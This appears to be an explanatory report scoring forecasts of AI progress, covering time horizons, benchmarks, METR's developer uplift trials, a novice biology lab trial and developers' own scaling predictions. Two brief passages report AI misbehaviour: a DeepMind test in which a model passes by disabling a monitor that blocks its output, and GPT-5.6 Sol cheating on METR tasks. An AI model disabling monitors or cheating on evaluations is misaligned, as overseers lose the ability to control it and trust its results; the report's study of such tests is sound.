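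Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had been less than 4% in Kokotajlo's version of their model, and even lower in the other versions.

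If the estimate is right, the model failed badly, with a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits. But nobody measured the speed-up directly. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2. The forecasts for 2027 are still unresolved.

The update also shows a weakness of the 65% figure. In the earlier grading, the effect of AI on software research was one of the measures behind schedule. By November, the group estimated that this effect was five months ahead of the scenario. An average pace measured in 2025 is a poor guide to later dates if AI increasingly speeds up its own development, as *AI 2027* assumed it would.

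### A forecast withdrawn within weeks

Ajeya Cotra answered the AI Digest survey a week before the o3 announcement and finished third. In January 2026 she reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. She noted that this was the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate practical usefulness.

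Cotra then recorded forecasts for the end of 2026. The longest time horizon METR had reported at 50% success was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Since 2019, time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. At that rate, the record would reach somewhat less than 20 hours. She thought growth might have sped up recently, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

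In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Her new guess was that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The 12-hour estimate was half of Cotra's median forecast, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true value might have been barely above the old record. The estimate alone therefore did not refute her forecast, and she relied more on the individual tasks. METR's collection included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would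 take a person weeks or months. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

The January forecast is still the one to score, because a forecaster who could replace predictions as evidence came in would rarely be wrong. But it may never get a reliable score, because METR had too few long tasks to distinguish between the best models, and Cotra, who had joined METR, doubted that her colleagues could create enough.

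Cotra also questioned whether time horizons mean much at this length. A team usually can't split a one-hour task, but it can split a project that would take one person a month. An AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore handle far longer projects by splitting them up. A colleague suggested instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. Cotra doubted that every project can be divided so easily, since working out how to divide a six-month project might take two months.

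People also expected time horizons to grow faster than they did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Actual progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps.

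Cotra's other January forecasts included combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed a bit high, but after seeing Opus 4.6 she again thought it was about right. AI Digest's second survey also covers progress in 2026, so its final results won't be available until the year is over.

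### The LEAP panel

Respondents to the AI Digest survey chose to take part because they were interested in AI progress. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute instead drew up lists of experts whom policymakers might consult. LEAP's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

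Murphy and colleagues found that staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for these differences, which barely changed the results. However, if the laboratory staff who declined knew more about unreleased models than those who accepted, weighting cannot make up for that missing knowledge.

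The panel made its LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which matched the median expert's forecast for 2030 and was more than double the 14% forecast for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The reader who pointed out how few problems were in the set also argued that the improvement was smaller than it looked. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems. The four best earlier models solved only one each, but together they solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that AI systems could already solve.

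This objection accounts for some of the miss, but not all of it. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems out of 15. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 only about 5% of the time. Luck is a somewhat better explanation than this figure suggests, because the forecast was for the best score among many models, and at least one of them is likely to be lucky.

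The panel's time horizon forecasts also soon looked low. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. This is a stricter standard than the 50% in Cotra's forecast, so the times are shorter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

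Panellists also estimated when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' other forecast, an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December 2026, means doubling about every seven months. At that rate the time horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, well before 2030. The typical expert either expected a marked slowdown after 2026 or did not compare the two answers. The superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts on this question, although the experts had expected faster AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

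This survey also repeated a question from the panel's first, nine months earlier, about how important AI will be to society by 2040. Panellists divided their probability among levels of a scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level changed as follows:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
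|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Some participants' answers changed more than the averages did. 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The share of experts who thought that something comparable to electricity was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

Even after these changes, most panellists' views were far from those of the AI Futures Project. The panellists forecast when a majority of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen this century. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.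 The Forecasting Research Institute collected these answers six months before Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027, so newer evidence may explain part of the gap.

### FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis

In its first survey, in summer 2025, the LEAP panel forecast the best score on the first three difficulty tiers of FrontierMath. The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

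| Date | Median expert | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% |

The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, almost ten points above the experts' median forecast. It was still just below the median expert's 75th percentile of 41.3%, so the result was not very surprising. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were closer, despite being made about half a year earlier, but this was partly because the errors of those who answered before o3 and those who answered after it cancelled out. LEAP's panellists also started from a lower baseline, 19% instead of the 24% that most AI Digest respondents saw.

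The forecasts for later years now look much too low. In January 2026, Cotra expected about 80% by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The LEAP question does not cover Tier 4, whose problems are harder than those in the first three tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes them as exceptionally difficult and at research level. A model that solves nearly all of them can presumably solve far more than 55% of the easier problems, and probably more than 75%.

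The official result could still come out lower. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 revision fixed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Under LEAP's rules, the official result should then come from a run on the April 2025 version. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit on that version if the stored answer is wrong. If every error had this effect and the errors were spread evenly, a perfect mathematician would score only 58%, though many of the errors may have been less serious. The experts' forecasts of the official score could still prove too high, even though they underestimated AI.

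A similar problem affects the panel's forecasts on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of them. The median estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them said 10% or less and another quarter said at least 50%.

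A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was produced with AI in November 2026, but the 2027 question will almost certainly still resolve as "no". In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years' wait after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A proof from November 2026 can't meet these conditions before late 2028. It could meet them by the end of 2030, but recognition took seven years for the only Millennium Prize Problem solved earlier, the Poincaré conjecture. If AI only assisted with the proof, five specialists would also have to agree that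 its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

Mayland had found the waiting period before answering, and gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. The median expert gave 10% for 2027, which makes little sense given the waiting period, so many experts had probably overlooked it and were forecasting the date of a proof. If so, they gave a 10% chance to something that happened more than a year before the deadline, a surprisal of 3.3 bits. But because of the waiting period, the official outcome will make their forecast look too high. The 2030 forecasts will also be hard to interpret, since some panellists allowed for the delay and others did not.

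Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, but it has no two-year wait. The median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Only 17 people had contributed, so these figures are weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which is about the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports these panellists' view of how fast AI would progress in mathematics, but it does not show that they were right to rely on Hassabis's statement.

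## Can experts predict how much AI will help people in controlled studies?

In 2021 and 2022, most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. For two controlled trials in 2025, most forecasters expected AI to help people much more than it did. Both errors have occurred in biology. Specialists in biology and biosecurity thought AI would need years longer than it did to match leading virologists on a written test. Another panel, made up of similar specialists and superforecasters, later overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory.

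### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

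While the trial was still running, METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% more time, so sampling noise does not explain the forecasting error. The least optimistic machine learning expert predicted no effect, and three quarters of the machine learning experts predicted a time saving of at least 20%.

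METR gave the experts a description of the study design, a list of the projects and figures on the developers' experience with AI. It wrongly told them that 25% of the developers had used Cursor before, when the true share was 44%. The correct figure would probably have made the experts more optimistic, so the mistake probably does not explain why their predictions were wrong.

The payment rule may have encouraged some exaggeration. Experts predicted the ratio of working time without AI to working time with it, and METR paid them $50 (for some, $100) multiplied by one minus the squared error, with a minimum of zero. Someone who predicted a 38% saving gave a ratio of 1.61. The measured ratio was 0.84, so they earned about $20 of a possible $50. Someone who expected AI to halve the working time earned nothing, and would have lost no more by predicting a larger saving. Becker and colleagues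 acknowledge that the minimum makes the rule improper, but it seems unlikely to have moved the average forecast by much.

A better explanation is that the experts relied on earlier research. Two experiments had found speedups of 56% and 21% on programming tasks, and the experts' average forecasts were almost exactly midway between them. But those experiments used artificial tasks. In one, programmers had to write a basic web server, and a model had probably seen many similar programs in training. METR's developers worked on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, with high standards and many unwritten conventions. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and often had to clean up the ones they accepted. They also knew the code well, so they needed less help. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that each of these factors contributed to the slowdown, but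 the trial was too small to separate their effects.

The developers' own forecasts were useful in other ways. The correlation between predicted and actual working times was about 0.6, so the developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest time savings, of a third or more. The forecasts also improved the measurement of AI's effect. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. The developers forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Comparing average times gives a slowdown of 34%, and adjusting for the forecast difficulty reduces it to 19%.

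Even after weeks of using AI, the developers could not judge its overall effect. A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. This difficulty may partly explain why AI slowed them down. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so they would presumably have used it less if they had noticed that it was slowing them down.

One trial with 16 people cannot establish how AI affects programmers in general. An outside reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimated the average effect across many possible trials, assuming that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine or economics. It estimated a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed programmers down on average. In one version, the 95% interval for the average effect ran from 55% less time to 193% more. The width of that interval depends heavily on the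 assumption about variation, because a single trial contains no information about how much results vary between trials. The experts were wrong about this trial, which is what METR had asked them to predict, but they could still have been roughly right about programmers in general.

### Why the repeat gave no clear answer

In August 2025, METR began a larger study with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and it published an account in February 2026 (METR, 2026). When AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

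METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. By late 2025, more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to join. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, so the data left out tasks on which AI would have saved 90% of the time.

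Other problems arose after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some worked on something else while an AI agent worked on a task, so they could not say how long that task had taken.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, based on its conversations with participants. The ten returning developers went from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less, which also suggests a larger speedup, but the sample is small and their confidence interval includes zero effect. Anyone forecasting this study's result would have had to predict which tasks developers would withhold as well as what AI could do.

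Surveys avoid the problem of withheld tasks but rely on the kind of judgement that the developers got wrong. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

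Looking back, the median respondent estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. This does not contradict the trial, which studied different people and measured speed rather than value. For March 2027, the median respondent predicted a factor of 2.5. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether their later reports match that prediction, but not whether the reports or the prediction are accurate.

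### A virology test passed years early

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions about what went wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. The test is hard even for specialists. OpenAI's o3 answered only 43.8% of the questions correctly but outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*.

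In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Of the experts, 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most participants expected. AI had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

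An error this large so soon after the survey suggests that many participants did not know what the latest models could do. The superforecasters made much the same mistake as the biologists, so expertise in virology neither caused most of the error nor did much to prevent it.

The survey also asked how such results would change the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The influenza estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, a test result that the experts had predicted for the next decade should have increased the risk fivefold.

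### Novices in a laboratory

A model that does well on a written test may still be unable to help an untrained person do the work. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the researchers involved, gives this as the reason for a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

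For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resembled stages in producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

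The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 participants without AI did so, as did four of the 77 with AI.

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues had collected predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues had also made their own assumptions about success rates when they decided how many participants to recruit. The forecasts in this table are medians, and the last two columns are calculated from them:

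| Source | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The researchers' planning assumptions were further from the result than the panel's forecasts were, although such assumptions are not necessarily best guesses.

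The way the trial counted success explains little of the forecasters' error. Participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as failures, which forecasters may not have allowed for. But even if every success came from the 128 people who attended regularly, their success rates would be only 7.8% without AI and 6.3% with it. The researchers also relaxed the standard for one core task before they knew who had used AI, and this change could only have raised the success rates.

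The measured rates are uncertain because there were so few successes. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence intervals are 3% to 14% without AI and 2% to 13% with it. For the group without AI, the superforecasters' forecast of 8% and the whole panel's 12% fall within the interval, but the virologists' 30% does not. All the forecasts in the table for the group with AI fall outside its interval.

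The differences between the forecaster groups are uncertain too. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and the superforecasters with all the experts, and found no statistically significant difference. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for the group with AI (p = 0.065). When they repeatedly drew random samples from their respondents, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest more than three quarters of the time. This order is likely, but a different set of 17 virologists might have changed it.

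### Predicting the unaided group

To forecast uplift, people have to predict how participants will do both with and without AI. The virologists made the worst forecasts for both groups, 23 points too high without AI and 35 points too high with it. These errors largely cancelled out, so their implied uplift was 11 points too high, compared with 9 for the superforecasters and 16 for the whole panel.

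The virologists' forecast looks like the best when measured as a ratio. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 1.3, but the main result is too uncertain to test any of the forecast ratios. Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the virologists' main error may have been misjudging how hard the work is for a beginner, rather than how much AI would help. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that the main measure had produced few successes, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

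A wrong forecast for the unaided group can also leave the trial with too few participants to reliably detect an effect. Hong and colleagues recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they had assumed, but the actual chance was much lower because far fewer people succeeded than expected. They calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Even if AI had multiplied the odds by 2.7, as the panel's median forecasts imply, the trial would have had a substantial chance of finding no significant effect.

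Active Site writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair reading, but AI may still have had a smaller effect. On the cell culture task, which required keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of participants succeeded with AI and 55% without it (p = 0.059), and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

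The unaided success rate on cell culture also surprised the researchers. They had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. On the other core tasks, the researchers had overestimated how well novices would do. An expert's sense of which skills are hard to learn is apparently not a reliable guide to where beginners will fail.

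### Why experts can underrate a test and overrate practical help

A forecaster mainly has to judge the model to predict a test score, but to predict uplift they also have to judge whether people will ask the model the right questions, notice when it is wrong and manage to carry out good advice. Forecasters who underestimate the model can still overestimate how much it helps if they overestimate how easily beginners can use it. Someone who raised all their forecasts after underestimating AI on the virology test would have done worse on the laboratory trial.

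Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, using technical terms that a novice might not know. A novice may also follow a bad answer, where an expert could recognise it and ask a better question. In the trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials for one of the core tasks. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

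Some of the necessary skills may also be easier to learn by watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The AI group might have done better if they had used the models more effectively, since 40% of them never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But participants who used AI more or uploaded more pictures were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

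In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI did much better on written biology questions than novices with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. Novices can evidently get good answers from a model when a task requires only answers, which supports the view that much of the difficulty lies in the laboratory.

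The laboratory participants seem to have judged AI more realistically than METR's programmers did. Between the second and eighth weeks, those who had AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Perhaps failure was easier to see in the laboratory, where novices whose cells died knew the advice had not worked, than in programming, where slow work still produced a finished task. Like the participants without AI, the forecasters had to imagine its help instead of trying it on these tasks.

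### What the result did to estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked their panel about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Experts in the earlier biological risk study gave the same figure before anyone knew that o3 had matched the best virology team, and they said such a result would raise the risk to 1.5%. The panels were different and the questions not identical, but the similarity is a reason to doubt that people change their estimates as much as they say they will. Some of the later panel may also not have heard of the result, or may have thought it less important than the earlier experts did.

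Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 (40%) lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, although Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters who best predicted the trial were fairly similar to the rest. The top 15, ranked by a score for percentile forecasts, were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median risk estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Six lowered their estimates, eight did not change them and one raised theirs.

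A small reduction is reasonable, because the trial tested only some of the skills an attacker would need and used models that would soon be out of date. But the panel thought a different result would matter. If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%.

In the second survey, the forecasters did not expect such results soon. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of little more than one participant in a group of 77. The forecasters had seen one another's earlier answers and the 2025 result, which makes their agreement less impressive. They may also have relied too heavily on the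 2025 success rate, which was based on four people. Even if newer models gave no extra help, chance alone could easily produce a success rate of 3% or 10% in a repeat of the same size.

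## Do AI developers and evaluators predict their own test results?

Most of the forecasters described so far worked outside the organisations whose models or tests they were predicting. A developer has better information, including the results of smaller models trained in the same way, and an evaluator knows its own tasks. Some developers and evaluators have made predictions, but they have published little that outsiders can score.

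### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions based on smaller models. One concerned the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI trained models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted this curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the final loss, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. Because b is negative, more computing power brings the loss closer to c but never below it. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which was not in the training data. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

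A low loss does not tell anyone which tasks a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. They used the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and assumed that it follows this rule:

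−E[ln(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The left side is the average negative logarithm of the pass rate over the problems in a group. It is zero if the model always succeeds. The researchers estimated α and k from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

Suppose the average is 2.0 for a model with a thousandth of the computing power, and it falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in computing power. After three such increases, it is 2.0 × 0.8³, or about 1.02. The typical pass rate (the geometric mean) then rises from e^(−2.0), or 14%, to e^(−1.02), or 36%.

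OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended, using only information available before training began. It published a graph for the third-easiest group of problems, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI did not publish the size of that miss or any prediction intervals, so outsiders can't calculate how surprising it was. The predictions also can't be combined into a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%, because they omit the hardest problems and average the logarithms of pass rates instead of the pass rates themselves.

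The omission matters for safety because people who worry about dangerous abilities mostly want to know when a model will first have them. If the small models never solve a problem, there is no curve to extend, so the method cannot predict when a larger model will first solve it.

OpenAI describes no prediction for MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which Hypermind's forecasters were 14 points too low. Multiple-choice scores may be harder to extrapolate than programming results. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the way a model's choice depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options, as well as on how much it gives the right answer.

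### The task on which a decline reversed

OpenAI gave one example of an ability that remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The task asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 loses $85 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the person happens to win. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model first sees solved examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose. It then gets a case where a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. A model that has learned from the examples to look only at the outcome will answer wrongly.

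Anyone who had extended the downward trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4. But OpenAI does not report registering a prediction for this task, so the result isn't a failed prediction like the one on the easiest programming problems. Another research group had also recently found similar reversals, a warning that this trend could reverse too.

OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before it started training large models, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. This would be stricter than its practice for GPT-4, when it only had to register predictions before training finished.

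### Google DeepMind's forecasters

Google DeepMind asked outside professional forecasters to predict when AI would pass the tests in its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about the company's testing, Phuong (2024) described an exercise from late 2023 in which superforecasters estimated when leading models would reach certain critical capability levels. They broadly agreed that this would happen soon, in 2025 or 2027 for some of the levels, though Phuong did not say which ones.

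A model can pass a test without reaching a critical level. In one test, a model has to write an angry email containing a swear word, but a monitor blocks swear words in its output. The model passes if it realises this and disables the monitor. Phuong said the tests were definitely not at the level where radical action would be justified. A model could therefore pass them well before it became dangerous, and a forecast could be right about the test results but wrong about when a model reaches a critical level.

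Test scores rose quickly at first. Most went up by about 20% in the two or three months between two versions of DeepMind's Gemini model, and a few weeks of work to improve the results added roughly another 30%. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had also raised its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's change fits the forecasters' expectation of rapid progress, but it can't be used to judge a forecast about DeepMind's levels, because each company defines its own levels.

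DeepMind was also looking for a way to estimate how close a failing model is to passing. One method is to let a person choose the best of several actions the model proposes, and to measure this help in bits. Choosing one action out of eight, for example, provides at most three bits. If each new version of a model needs fewer bits, the company can extend the trend to estimate when it will need none. Phuong presented this as initial work and gave no predictions based on it.

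### The poll of METR staff

Around December 2025, a METR employee informally asked colleagues how long the 50% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. At the time, the longest METR had published was 2 hours 42 minutes. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. About half of the respondents were technical researchers. The organiser thought the respondents might expect slightly faster progress than the rest of the staff.

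These averages imply a median of roughly 22 hours, or three doublings in about a year. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have reached only about 10 hours. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast was similar, with a median of 24 hours.

The forecasts applied only if METR still reported a comparable measure at the end of 2026, which respondents considered about 60% likely. They knew that METR had too few long tasks, and the shortage soon made its measurements less reliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks took people that long.

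In June, METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | Above 16 hours? | Above 32 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | No | No |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Yes | Yes |

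A scoring rule could therefore have decided both of the poll's questions. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, both thresholds have been passed. The result would be at the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast and, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, at about the 80th percentile of the staff's implied forecast. Both forecasts would then have been too low, but not remarkably so.

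The comparison is rough because METR added much longer tasks, and the human working times for the new set are mostly estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had already cited estimated times as one reason not to take the exact numbers literally. Someone would also have to decide whether the new measure is close enough to the old one to settle the poll.

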